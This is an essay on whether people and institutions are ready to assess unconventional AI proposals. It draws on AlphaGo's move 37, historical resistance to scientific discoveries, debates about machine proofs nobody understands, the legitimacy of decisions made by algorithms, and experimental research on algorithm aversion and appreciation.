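# Whether people are ready to take unconventional AI proposals seriously, and what institutions that would need

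## What counts as an unconventional machine proposal, and as taking it seriously

AI systems now propose proofs, engineering designs, medical treatments and plans, including some that no specialist in the field would have suggested. Whoever receives such a proposal has to decide how much effort to spend on it, how to check it and whether to act on it. The question is partly whether individuals can tell good strange ideas from bad ones, and partly how journals, hospitals, companies and regulators decide who checks a proposal, who may act on it and who is responsible for the result. The best-known strange machine idea that turned out well comes from the board game Go.

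In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a Korean professional with 18 world titles. At move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo, playing black, placed a stone on the fifth line from the right-hand edge, diagonally next to a white stone that Lee had just put on the fourth. This move, called a shoulder hit, is an ordinary way to press down on an opponent, but players usually make it from the fourth line, because pressing from the fifth lets the opponent take solid territory along the side. Google Arts & Culture quotes Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost to an earlier version of AlphaGo and then advised DeepMind, as saying that the move went "against all conventional teaching".

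Google used AlphaGo's own data to put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. One part of the program had learned from records of human games to estimate which moves a person would choose, and another part read ahead and estimated the chance of winning. Michael Redmond, the professional who gave the English commentary, told the American Go E-Journal the next day that the move was at the edge of what the program would search, and that reading ahead then made it the first choice. He added that he still did not "really understand the mechanics of it". The 1 in 10,000 figure estimates how often people would play the move, not how likely the move is to be good. Google gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game.

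Redmond at first took the stone for a transmission error, according to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, whose writer was watching the game. The other commentator said he had thought it was a mistake. Lee spent nearly 15 minutes on his reply. A day later, Redmond called the whole game "exquisite".

AlphaGo won that game, but move 37 may not have been the reason. The game lasted 211 moves, and Redmond thought Lee had a good chance until the middle of it, then played a few slack moves. Better evidence for the move came three years later, when AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reviewed the game with KataGo, a stronger program. KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move.

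### Unconventional for whom, and in what way

An unconventional proposal is an answer, design or plan that the relevant experts would have thought unlikely to work or would not have tried. The definition has to refer to a particular community at a particular time. Surprising one expert, even the best one, does not make a proposal unconventional. AlphaGo's move 102 in the first game of the match clearly surprised Lee, but Redmond had been expecting it. By April 2017, Google DeepMind could quote a world champion, Zhou Ruiyang, as feeling that no move was impossible to play any more, so a fifth-line shoulder hit would have surprised fewer players by then.

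The definition also does not depend on quality. A machine can beat every expert with proposals that all of them would recognise. Redmond found AlphaGo's play in the first game strong but not original. People make unconventional proposals too. Lee opened the same game in a very unusual way, apparently to throw the program off course, and got into trouble.

Proposals can be strange in their content, in the reasoning behind them, or in both, and the sensible response differs.

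The first kind of unconventional proposal is a surprising answer that rests on reasoning experts can follow. AlphaGo's move 40 in the fifth game is a good example. In *Challenge Match*, Fan wrote that the move went beyond anything the onlookers had imagined, but that they all agreed it was right once they saw it. He also explained in ordinary Go terms that it loosely connected white's groups on the left and right, limited black at the top and began to enclose the centre. Taking such a proposal seriously means reading the reasons and checking whether they hold. Fan's account calls for some caution because he was an adviser to DeepMind and wrote after AlphaGo had won, and good reasons are easier to find for a winning move.

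A machine can also reach a familiar answer by reasoning that nobody can follow. Suppose a program produces a proof, unreadable to any mathematician, of a statement that nearly all mathematicians already believed. The proof is the unconventional proposal, and people may accept it without scrutiny because they like its conclusion. The technology writer Mike Loukides (2018), in *The working relationship between AIs and humans isn't master/slave*, relayed a report of something similar in medicine: when IBM's Watson system agreed with a cancer doctor's treatment plan, the doctor took the agreement as only to be expected. Such agreement adds little unless the machine's answer rests on something other than the doctor's own assumptions. People should therefore ask what, if anything, independently supports a familiar answer. In mathematics, a computer can also check every step, which can confirm a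 proof that no person understands.

Move 37 was strange in both respects when AlphaGo played it. Experts would not have played it, and they could not say why the program had. This second condition is called opacity, which means that the users of a result cannot follow why it holds or how the machine reached it. When people have neither expectation nor reasoning to go on, they can only try the proposal out or look at how earlier proposals from the same source have fared. A proposal can later leave this group. Fan, who had watched AlphaGo for months, saw within seconds how the stone at move 37 connected with the others on the board.

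### The stages of taking a proposal seriously

Taking a proposal seriously means giving it the examination, testing or action that its stakes and its chance of being right warrant, which does not require believing it. Suppose that a proposal has a 1% chance of being right, that it would save a research group 1,000 hours of work if it were, and that a two-hour check would settle the matter. Checking would save about ten hours on average and take two, so the group should check even if it thinks the proposal is almost certainly wrong. If acting on a wrong proposal would waste 50 hours, the group should not act without checking, because it should expect to gain ten hours and lose nearly 50.

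What seriousness demands therefore depends on how far the proposal has got.

| Stage | What happens | What taking the proposal seriously means |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | Someone competent sees that there is a proposal to consider | Not discarding it as noise merely because it looks odd |
| Examined | People who know the field look for reasons for and against it | Spending time in proportion to the stakes, and giving a reason for any rejection |
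| Tested | The proposal meets a check that it could fail | Choosing a check that bears on what the proposal claims, and abiding by the result |
| Acted on | Someone commits money, safety or reputation to it | Limiting the loss if it is wrong, and keeping a way to stop |
| Adopted | It becomes ordinary practice | Watching for settings in which it no longer works |

Most proposals should stop early. A reviewer who reads a weak proposal for ten minutes, finds the flaw and rejects it has taken it seriously. The problem is when a proposal stops at some stage for a reason unrelated to its merits. Redmond's first reading of move 37 as a transmission error is a small example from the first stage. If he had been a busy referee with a stack of submissions, he might never have looked again.

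A proposal can also be acted on before anyone examines or tests it. In the match, AlphaGo's move was played before any human had examined it, and playing it was the test. That is tolerable when the worst result is a lost game, but proposals that are expensive or irreversible to carry out have to be examined and tested first.

### Two errors, and the trade between them

A false dismissal is rejecting or neglecting a proposal that was right, and a false acceptance is acting on one that was wrong. Both terms describe outcomes, so even a careful reviewer can make either mistake. A professional advising a player in the second game, with only human teaching to rely on, would probably have vetoed move 37, which would have been a false dismissal.

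In the fourth game, a spectator could have made the opposite error by trusting AlphaGo's strange moves because move 37 had been brilliant. AlphaGo went wrong after Lee's move 78, and the strange moves that followed had no hidden merit. The Go programmer Anders Kierulf showed in *Wishful Thinking* that moves 87 and 161 were threats the opponent could easily refute, and that they lost points or reduced later opportunities.

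The fifth game showed again that observers could not tell these cases apart by strangeness alone. At move 58 AlphaGo made an exchange after which a group of its own stones died, and to onlookers it looked like another collapse. When Fan studied the program's data, he found that its estimated chance of winning had barely changed, with none of the confusion seen in the fourth game. The estimate was 56% after move 26 and had passed 70% by move 68, although Fan thought AlphaGo might have missed a chance to settle the game sooner. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2016), left open whether an early move in that game was a mistake or a creative new idea. Fan's check was better than a glance at the board, but the estimate came from the same program that chose the move, so it could share the program's errors.

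Suppose a laboratory receives 100 machine proposals for new catalysts, of which ten would work, and its chemists can judge them only by how plausible they look. With a strict standard, they act on 12, of which four work. That makes six false dismissals and eight false acceptances. To miss fewer working catalysts, they relax the standard and act on 40, of which eight work. False dismissals fall to two, but false acceptances rise to 32. Changing the standard reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. If the chemists instead put those 40 through a bench test that passes every working catalyst and one in eight of the rest, they again act on 12, of which eight work. That leaves two false dismissals and four false acceptances, fewer of both than under the strict standard.

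Accepting a bad proposal is a more visible error than rejecting a good one. When a catalyst fails in the plant, people complain and someone has to pay for the failure, but chemists who discard one that would have worked see no sign of their mistake and may go on believing for years that their standard is a good one. An institution that counts only its visible mistakes will therefore tend to set the standard too high.

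Counting either error also requires an agreed meaning of "right". Lee's move 78 won him the fourth game, and commentators called it brilliant. But AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) found that KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead against the same move. The move worked because AlphaGo answered it badly. Whether it was right depends on whether the standard is beating the actual opponent or holding up against the best reply.

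### Readiness, and why move 37 was an easy case

Readiness requires the willingness to look at a proposal, the capacity to check it and the authority to act on it. Each is of little use without the others. Hospital staff who are eager to use a machine's suggestions but cannot evaluate them will accept bad ones. An engineer who has checked an odd design and found it sound still cannot use it if their employer has no procedure for approving it.

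Taking an unconventional machine proposal seriously requires the capacity to evaluate it, though the problem is commonly treated as one of willingness alone. The cancer doctor in the report that Loukides relayed seems plainly unwilling, since he took the system to be incompetent whenever it disagreed with him. Loukides gives no figures, so the story is little evidence of how often doctors behave this way, but his explanation is more useful: a human consultant who announced a different treatment and refused to explain it would get the same reception, and would deserve it. The doctor needs a way to find out whether the other opinion takes account of a factor he missed, or overlooks something he knows about the patient's history. Urging him to be more open-minded would not give him that.

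Loukides goes further and holds that the underlying rationale is the whole issue. This seems too strong. The Go professionals got very little rationale from AlphaGo, but by the end of the match they had good grounds for respecting its judgement because they had watched it win. People can check a proposal by trying it as well as by examining the reasons for it. Loukides concedes that reasons are much harder to extract from deep learning, the technique behind AlphaGo, than from the original Watson. Where nobody can extract them, the capacity to check a proposal has to mean the capacity to run a trial.

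Few trials are as convenient as that one. The rules of Go stayed the same throughout the match and defined winning clearly. The result also came quickly, since the second game lasted nearly five hours. According to the American Go E-Journal, AlphaGo's evaluation had favoured it from about halfway, while the professional commentators still could not tell who was ahead. Anyone who doubted the program at that point could see the result by the evening. DeepMind risked one game out of five and, at worst, some embarrassment and a million-dollar prize, which it gave away anyway. The complete record of moves survives, so a stronger program could check the decision years later.

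The match also did not require anyone to decide whether to act on the program's choices. A member of the DeepMind team placed the stones where the program indicated. He did not have to agree with move 37, justify it to a superior, or answer for it if it had lost the game. In that sense, move 37 was hardly a proposal, because nobody was in a position to turn it down.

The cancer doctor has none of these advantages. He and his colleagues may disagree about whether a longer life or a more comfortable one is the better outcome. The result may take years to appear, and even then a single recovery or death does not show which plan was better, because the same patient cannot also try the other plan. If the machine's plan is wrong, the patient is harmed and the doctor has to explain why he approved it.

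## Five views of whether people are ready

Suppose the cancer doctor rejects the AI's plan. One colleague might call him prejudiced. Another might be relieved, having seen too many doctors follow whatever the computer recommended. A third might say that nobody in the hospital understands why the plan should work, so it can't be adopted yet. A fourth might say that the doctor had ten minutes for the case and no way to test the plan. A fifth might point out that even a correct plan needs the patient's consent and approval from someone with the authority to give it.

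Scientists, mathematicians and philosophers have defended each of these positions as a general account of how people handle machine proposals. They disagree about facts, such as how often strange proposals are right, and about what a proposal needs besides being right. Few hold only one of the five.

### People dismiss good machine ideas too readily

The claim that experts resist good ideas is much older than modern AI. In 1961 the sociologist Bernard Barber published "Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery" in the journal *Science*, complaining in the subtitle that this resistance had received far less scrutiny than religious and ideological resistance. He traced it to things that ordinarily help scientists, such as well-supported theories, trusted methods, specialisation and respect for standing. One of his examples is a paper that the physicist Lord Rayleigh submitted to the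 British Association for the Advancement of Science, which was missing his name. The committee rejected it as the work of a crank, then found merit in it after learning who had written it.

Barber was writing about human discoverers, but his argument extends easily to machines:

1. Scientists judge a new idea partly by whether it fits what they already believe, and partly by the standing of whoever proposes it.
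2. An unconventional machine proposal does badly on both counts.
3. Enough of these proposals are right to repay the cost of examining them.
4. Experts who reject a good idea seldom see what they have lost, so they do not learn to reject fewer.

If all four are true, people will go on rejecting good machine ideas until something forces them to look.

The first premise has plenty of support. *Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries* (Campanario, 2009) reviews cases in which 19 future Nobel laureates met resistance from other scientists and 24 met it from journal editors or referees. *The puzzle of scientific progress* (2026) adds the examples of John Snow's proposal that contaminated water spreads cholera and Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift. The slides *obstructions to new ideas*, which cite Barber, explain such resistance with the hypothesis that scientists' picture of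 their field matures by about the age of 30, much as a first language does, so later ideas fall outside it almost by definition. The comparison with language is only an analogy.

Neglect can also do great harm. *A De in the life of cholera* recounts how a 1959 paper by the researcher S. N. De received three citations in its first few years, though later work on the cholera toxin drew on it. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg attributed millions of needless deaths to the older thinking about the disease.

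The weak point is the third premise, that enough strange proposals are right. These lists include only ideas that turned out well, because wrong ideas don't win Nobel Prizes, so they can't show how often referees' rejections are mistaken. Suppose referees have wrongly rejected five great discoveries. If they rejected 50 strange ideas in all, a tenth of their rejections were mistakes and they should change their habits, but if they rejected 5,000, they did an excellent job.

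Some scientists remembered as martyrs had critics with reasonable objections. Ignaz Semmelweis, who had doctors in Vienna wash their hands in chlorine solution to prevent deadly infections after childbirth, is a standard example of a scientist whose colleagues refused to listen. *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* (2025) attributes his rejection mostly to premature publication. His 1847 hypothesis attributed the infections only to matter from corpses, which could not explain deaths that followed contact with a living patient's infected tumour. A broader version and a second trial in 1848 dealt with this problem, but the first version had already drawn the criticism. *Scientific novelty beyond the experiment* argues more generally that conservative reviewers prevent errors as well as impede progress.

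Lederberg (2004) comes close to Barber's position in *resistance to scientific discovery*, a letter answering questions from Campanario. He called resistance "indispensable" and complained that scientists are too quick both to accept problematic work and to dismiss it. He also thought it worse for a scientist to be ignored than to be disputed. He wrote that his own discoveries had escaped the worst of this because other laboratories could easily repeat them.

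The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman perhaps comes closest to holding this view in its pure form today. In July 2026, the day after he received the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, he told the newsletter Understanding AI he was confident that AI would very soon be "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do", and that he wanted people to "grapple with that reality" (*Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*). In September, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. A quarrel over credit followed, and Tsimerman complained that the main news was "getting buried a little bit", as quoted in Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'*. Understanding AI also found that the quarrel had overshadowed the mathematics.

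Tsimerman is concerned that his colleagues infer too little from the proof about the proposals still to come, so his case depends on a forecast about AI, whereas Barber's depended on the history of science. Barber's complaint was also about false dismissals, and few mathematicians thought this proof was wrong. Tsimerman had announced in July that he was joining OpenAI's safety team, which gives him an interest in how people see the technology, though he said he wanted to draw people into work on its dangers.

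### People accept machine ideas too readily

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett made the best-known case for the opposite worry, that people will trust AI too much, in "Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research", published in *Nature* in 2024. They sorted scientists' hopes for AI into four roles. As an oracle, it reads the literature and suggests hypotheses. As a surrogate, it produces data that would otherwise come from sources such as human volunteers. As a quant, it analyses data too large or complex for people, and as an arbiter, it judges papers. In each role, AI appeals to scientists because it seems to make up for human limits, and Messeri and Crockett argued that this appeal leads to the excessive trust.

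Combined with arguments by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, their case runs as follows:

1. People judge badly how well they understand something, and a ready explanation makes them feel that they understand it better than they do.
2. AI systems supply such explanations cheaply, and scientists tend to think of them as more objective than people.
3. Researchers earn credit mainly for output, which gives them little reason to stop and check.
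4. When a whole field relies on the same tools, its members share the same blind spots, and fewer people are left who could notice an error.

The result, in Messeri and Crockett's words, would be a science in which "we produce more but understand less".

Messeri and Crockett described two other illusions besides the feeling of understanding something more deeply than one does. Researchers may believe they have explored every promising hypothesis when they have explored only those their tools can handle. They may also assume a tool is objective when it reflects the point of view of its data and its makers. The illusion of having explored everything matters particularly for unconventional proposals. A laboratory that uses a machine to search for new catalysts may think it has looked everywhere and lose interest in odd ideas from its own chemists.

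Narayanan and Kapoor make the point about incentives in their 2025 essay "Could AI slow science?". The number of scientific papers has grown enormously, but progress has not kept pace, and they argued that tools for producing more papers may not help. They compared this to adding lanes to a motorway when a toll booth is causing the queue. They also worried that a machine's good predictions could keep a poor theory in use, as extra circles once did for the Earth-centred model of the heavens.

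*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a paper on geometry and AI, jokes that mathematicians officially prove things by contradiction or induction but in practice also do it by intimidation, obfuscation, citation and authority, and that language models have learnt the last two "all too well". The joke suggests another way people could be fooled. Referees use confident prose and correct citations as rough signs of a competent author, and these signs are fairly reliable for human authors. But a system trained on millions of papers can reproduce them whether or not its argument holds, so a referee who relied on them would accept more bad proofs than before.

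The first premise, about ready explanations, is the easiest to attack when the proposal is strange. People have an illusion of understanding only if they feel they understand, and Redmond did not feel that he understood move 37. Messeri and Crockett's argument therefore fits a smooth summary of familiar research much better than a surprising design, which tends to make people wary.

Two things could still lead people to accept strange proposals too readily. Unlike AlphaGo, a language model can give a fluent rationale for an odd answer. And after a few famous successes, people may start to treat strangeness as a sign of depth, like a spectator who trusted AlphaGo's worthless moves in the fourth game. Either would produce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Experiments can measure how often this happens.

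None of these four authors wants scientists to refuse machine ideas altogether. Messeri and Crockett offered their categories as a framework for using the tools responsibly. Narayanan and Kapoor were asking about science as a whole, which could slow down even while individual researchers gained a good deal.

### Nobody has taken up a result that nobody understands

The American mathematician William Thurston gave the classic statement of this view in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), long before a machine had written a difficult proof in prose. He was answering the mathematical physicist Arthur Jaffe and the mathematician Frank Quinn, who had proposed separating speculative mathematics from rigorous proof and used his work as an example. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote the essay often forget he was defending his own mathematics.

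His argument, applied to a machine's proof, goes like this:

1. What mathematicians produce is "human understanding", and theorems are a means to it.
2. That understanding exists mainly in people's minds and in their dealings with one another, and written documents only support it.
3. A proof that nobody can explain tells people that a statement is true without giving them a new way to think.
4. A community has taken up a result only when its members can think with it.

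On this view a correct proof that nobody understands is unfinished work.

Two examples in the essay illustrate the first premise. People new to computers sometimes print out the first 10,000 prime numbers, then find that they did not really want the list. And when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a massive computation to prove that four colours are enough for any map, many mathematicians were unhappy. Thurston thought they were unhappy because they also wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and that doubts about the proof had little to do with it.

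Thurston's strongest evidence is an episode that reflects poorly on him. As a young man he quickly proved several dramatic theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, and wrote them up in a conventional and forbidding style. Within a couple of years people were leaving the field, and mathematicians were advising each other not to enter it because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He thought interesting questions remained, but newcomers found the key proofs too hard to learn and also needed theorems of their own to get credit for. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put far more effort into communication and mailed his working notes to a list that grew to about 1,200 people. A machine that produces correct theorems faster than he did and explains them worse might also drive people out of a field.

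Several mathematicians made Thurston's point about the Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford said it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much". Maynard and 24 other Fields medallists signed a letter calling problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for insight, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*.

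Gómez-Serrano still expects the proof to be useful after serious rewriting, and Brown University's *From the Lab* (2026) describes him as fully embracing AI in his research. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026) reported that Sébastien Bubeck, who led OpenAI's work on the problem, had told the symposium that spring that people might soon outsource thinking but could not outsource understanding. So the two sides of the September quarrel agree on much of the first premise.

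The fourth premise, that taking up a result means being able to think with it, is harder to defend. People often use results they do not understand, as Thurston himself says. As a graduate student he learned that he could cite a generally accepted theorem without reading its full proof. He also compares reading a paper in a familiar field to plugging in a new toaster without studying the manual. He has a good reply, though. Somebody did understand those theorems, and when he doubted one, he could ask around until he found a person who could explain it. There may be nobody who can explain an opaque proof.

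That reply works less well outside mathematics. A manufacturer that wants a better catalyst has taken up a machine's design once its plant runs on it, even if no chemist can say why it works. Even in mathematics, knowing that a statement is true is useful, since people can stop looking for counterexamples and start looking for a better proof. At the Stanford symposium, the Fields medallist Michael Freedman spoke about the possible arrival of verified answers to questions that mathematicians care about but do not understand. He called it "one of the most fascinating and exciting events" and likened it to aliens landing, according to The Stanford Daily.

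Jaffe and Quinn raised a different objection in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*. They argued that understanding comes on many levels, and that a mathematician of Thurston's extraordinary power should be careful about generalising from his own experience to other people's needs. They also read him as wanting less emphasis on rigour, which is unfair, because his essay expressly rejects any weakening of the standard of proof.

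One part of the essay is out of date. Thurston held that mathematicians could rely on their theorems because people thought critically about the ideas, and that fully formal proofs were for the time being "out of reach and mostly irrelevant". But mathematicians agreed that the Navier–Stokes proof was correct largely because software had checked it, as Gómez-Serrano told NPR, while they were still struggling with the ideas. People can now be confident in a result well before they understand it, a situation Thurston had little reason to consider. This doesn't affect his claim about what mathematics is for.

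### Checkers are scarcer than open minds

At the same Stanford symposium, the Fields medallist Terence Tao argued that mathematicians should look beyond whether AI can generate or verify a proof. He said the better test is whether someone "can give a talk about it and take questions". He then defined success in almost the same words as Thurston. Tao also discussed what is in short supply, referring to an "incentive gap" and to "proof digestion", by which he meant streamlining a proof, explaining it to others and connecting it with earlier work and future directions.

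With the contributions of two other speakers, the argument is:

1. Machines can produce proposals faster than qualified people can assess them.
2. Those people are mostly willing to look.
3. Automatic checking leaves a remainder of work that only people can do.
4. Few people have the training for that work, and the profession does not reward it well.

How many good proposals people miss then depends more on the time of competent checkers than on anyone's attitude.

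Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London and Leo de Moura, a co-founder of the Lean software, described the checking that Lean leaves to people. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Someone first has to write a formalisation, a version of the theorem and its proof in that language, using a shared library of definitions. According to The Stanford Daily, Buzzard warned that the existing libraries have many gaps and that AI may fill them with incorrect definitions. Lean would then correctly confirm a proof of the wrong theorem. Someone therefore has to compare the formal statements and definitions with what the paper means, and de Moura said that "this is still going to be a human activity".

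Economists have a general reason to expect such a shortage. In *Prediction Machines* (2018), Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argued that as machines lower the cost of prediction, whatever people use alongside it becomes more valuable, above all human judgement. By the same reasoning, when proposals take almost no effort to produce, the means of telling good ones from bad ones become scarce by comparison.

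Suppose a journal has enough referees to read 50 submissions a month, and one submission in ten is good. If it receives 50 a month, the referees read all five good ones. If it receives 500, they still read only 50, so on average they see five good papers and miss the other 45. Making the referees more open-minded wouldn't help, because they already judge fairly what they read. Doubling the number of referees would get about five more good papers read. An outsider who saw only that good papers were being neglected couldn't tell whether the cause was prejudice or a shortage of referees.

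The third premise, that some of the work will always fall to people, may not stay true in mathematics. In February 2026, mathematicians and an AI system called Gauss finished formally verifying the proofs that had won Maryna Viazovska the Fields Medal. OpenAI's tools wrote the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes proof. If machines also learn to write reliable definitions and readable explanations, much of the shortage could disappear. De Moura's remark about human activity is a prediction, and the field is changing quickly. The shortage should last longer in medicine or engineering. For example, no program can confirm that a drug is safe, and a clinical trial can't go faster than the disease it studies.

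The claim that people are willing also deserves some suspicion. Understanding AI interviewed more than 20 mathematicians who attended a symposium on AI that OpenAI co-sponsored. Many were optimistic about AI's effect on their own work, and a fair number had already found it helpful. This supports the claim, but people who attend such a symposium have already decided to take AI seriously. Unwillingness can also cause the shortage. A hospital whose doctors distrust a machine will not pay for staff to test its suggestions, and the doctors can then truthfully say they have no time. One way to separate the two explanations would be to give reviewers paid time and see whether they still reject strange proposals unread.

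Nobody at the symposium claimed that extra checkers alone would be enough. Tao's test requires a speaker who understands the proof, and he signed the medallists' letter, so his view is at least as close to Thurston's as to Buzzard and de Moura's.

### Being right does not give a proposal authority

The legal philosopher John Danaher set out the political version of the problem in "The Threat of Algocracy" (2016). Algocracy means rule by algorithm. Danaher built on the philosopher David Estlund's case against epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Estlund accepted that some people may know better than others what a government should do. He denied that their knowledge gives them a right to rule, because other people can still reasonably ask who made them the boss. Danaher's argument puts algorithms in the place of the experts:

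1. A decision that binds people has to be legitimate as well as good.
2. It is legitimate only if the people it binds can take some part in making it and can follow the reasons for it.
3. Officials increasingly rely on algorithms whose reasoning most people cannot follow.
4. The better the algorithms perform, the harder it becomes to justify overruling them.

If this is right, greater accuracy makes the problem worse, because an excellent algorithm removes a reason for people to keep deciding for themselves.

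Danaher considered two responses. People could resist, by keeping algorithms out of public decisions or by insisting on ones they can understand, but they would then give up some of the better results algorithms produce. Or they could accommodate the algorithms, for example by improving their own ability to keep up or by partnering with the machines. He doubted that either response would succeed without sacrificing other things people value in public decision-making.

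Critics have mostly challenged the second premise, about participation and reasons. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in "Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making" (2019) that people hold machines to a standard that human decision-makers do not meet. A judge's stated reasons may have little to do with what led to her decision, and nobody can inspect her brain to check. Henrik Skaug Sætra proposed in "A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence" (2020) that people could choose society's basic goals and leave the means to machines, as long as people kept controls and a backup.

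Both replies have merit, but neither fully answers Danaher's worry. People can question a judge, appeal against her ruling and sometimes remove her without being able to observe her thinking. Zerilli and colleagues have therefore weakened the demand for reasons more than the demand for participation. Sætra's proposal requires a clean separation between goals and means, which is often impossible. For example, if a machine recommends a harsher treatment because it slightly prolongs life, the recommendation partly determines the goal of treatment as well as the means.

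Danaher was writing about public decisions. His argument has little to do with whether a theorem is true, because a theorem does not bind anyone. It applies to mathematics only when someone has to decide how companies should use AI. After the medallists' letter, OpenAI set up an advisory group of mathematicians to help review and communicate its results, but NPR reported that the company told them they would not advise on the pace of its work. Understanding AI accepted the proof as a milestone but raised a related objection, criticising the company for spending millions of dollars to overtake an academic researcher, against the norms of the field.

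Hardly anyone concludes that accuracy is unimportant. Danaher counted the loss of good outcomes as a drawback of resisting, and a plan that went through every proper procedure but failed would be of little use to a patient.

### Four questions that divide them

Barber's argument and Messeri and Crockett's predict opposite mistakes, so part of the disagreement is about the source of the bias. The same person could make both mistakes, rejecting a machine's odd suggestion but accepting its fluent summary. People who reject an odd suggestion may be showing algorithm aversion, which means giving advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm, even when the algorithm does better than people. They may instead dislike the idea because it is strange, and would also reject it from a person they didn't know. Or they may be sensibly cautious because they have no way to check it. Each reason calls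 for a different remedy, and researchers can't tell which one applies by counting rejections.

People who agree about the psychology can still disagree about the hit rate, the share of proposals that turn out to be right. Suppose that checking a proposal takes ten hours and that a correct one saves 500. Checking then breaks even when 2% of proposals are right. Someone who thinks the hit rate is 5% will object to leaving proposals unread, while someone who thinks it is 0.5% will consider that good management. Tsimerman's forecast implies that the hit rate in mathematics is rising fast. If so, habits that were sensible two years ago may not be sensible now.

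Maynard and Freedman disagree about whether a check can replace understanding, and the answer probably depends on what people want the result for. A passed check is enough for someone who only needs to know that a theorem is true, or that a catalyst works under the test conditions. It is much less useful to someone who wants to adapt the catalyst to a new process or find the next theorem. It also doesn't help anyone who suspects that the check tested the wrong thing, which was Buzzard's concern about definitions.

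The last disagreement is over who may act on an AI's proposal, and better evidence would not end it. Even if a hospital knew how often the AI's proposals were right and had a decisive test for them, it would still have to settle whether the doctor, a committee or the patient makes the final decision.

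## Whether people mark down ideas for coming from a machine or for being strange

Researchers have mostly studied distrust of machines and distrust of strange ideas separately. Some give people the same advice or painting and change only its stated source. Others look at how reviewers treat novel ideas when every idea comes from a person. Researchers have done far more work on the effect of the source, and their results seem at first to contradict each other.

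### Advice from an algorithm

The standard evidence for algorithm aversion comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five experiments with between 206 and 1,036 participants each. Participants forecast either how well business students would do in their degree or how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on a person's forecasts or a statistical model's. Before choosing, some saw the model's earlier forecasts next to the true answers, some saw a person's, some saw both and some saw neither. People's forecasts had more error than the model's in every experiment, by 15–29% for the students and 90–97% for the airline passengers.

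Participants who saw the model perform became less likely to bet on it. In the first experiment, their confidence in the model averaged about 2.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.1 among people who had not seen its forecasts. Seeing a person make larger errors reduced confidence in that person in only one of the four experiments that tested this. Of the participants who saw both forecasters, 83% saw the model forecast more accurately. Even they tended to choose it less often than people who had never seen it perform, though in one experiment the difference was too small to be reliable. The correlation between seeing both forecasters and rejecting the model, calculated from the published test statistics, ranged from about 0.12 to 0.38.

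A strange answer can look like an error before anyone knows whether it is one, as move 37 did to Redmond. If people lose trust in a machine whenever it seems to make a mistake, a series of odd but correct proposals could reduce their trust as much as a series of real mistakes. These experiments did not test this conjecture, because participants learned the true answer after each forecast they saw.

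Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference, with people relying more on advice they thought came from an algorithm. The study measured how far people moved towards a piece of advice. Someone who guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 183 pounds, is told 163 and changes the guess to 173 has given the advice a weight of 50%. In one experiment, 202 people were all told 163 pounds, one pound off the truth. They gave this advice an average weight of 45% when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from other people. The preference appeared again when 215 people predicted the popularity of songs and when 286 predicted whom a stranger would find attractive. When 199 researchers predicted the outcome of the attraction experiment, they expected people to prefer human advice.

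Logg and colleagues pointed out that the two sets of results conflict less than people think. In the 2015 experiments, participants who had seen no forecasts chose the model more often than a person. Dietvorst and his co-authors had claimed only that seeing an algorithm err makes people less willing to use it, and later writers turned this into a claim that people distrust algorithms in general.

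The preference for algorithms also weakened when 403 people could choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. And 70 national security professionals who made forecasts for a living gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made their answers less accurate. The people who judge a new catalyst or a new proof usually resemble those professionals, since they have expertise and an opinion of their own.

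Two large reviews published in 2025 measured the overall pattern using Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average of −0.21, a small aversion to AI among consumers. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen response to the human option would be more favourable than a randomly chosen response to the AI option about 56% of the time. The results varied widely by topic and by the name researchers gave the AI. Only 67 of the 440 results measured what people did rather than what they said.

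*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies and tried to explain when people prefer AI and when they prefer humans. People favoured AI (*d* = 0.27) when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for it to consider them as individuals. Otherwise they favoured humans (*d* = −0.50). This fits the weight-guessing experiment, where the answer is a number and nobody's personal circumstances matter. It also fits *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025), a small study of 55 Colombian students, who would take factual questions to an AI but preferred people for social and moral ones.

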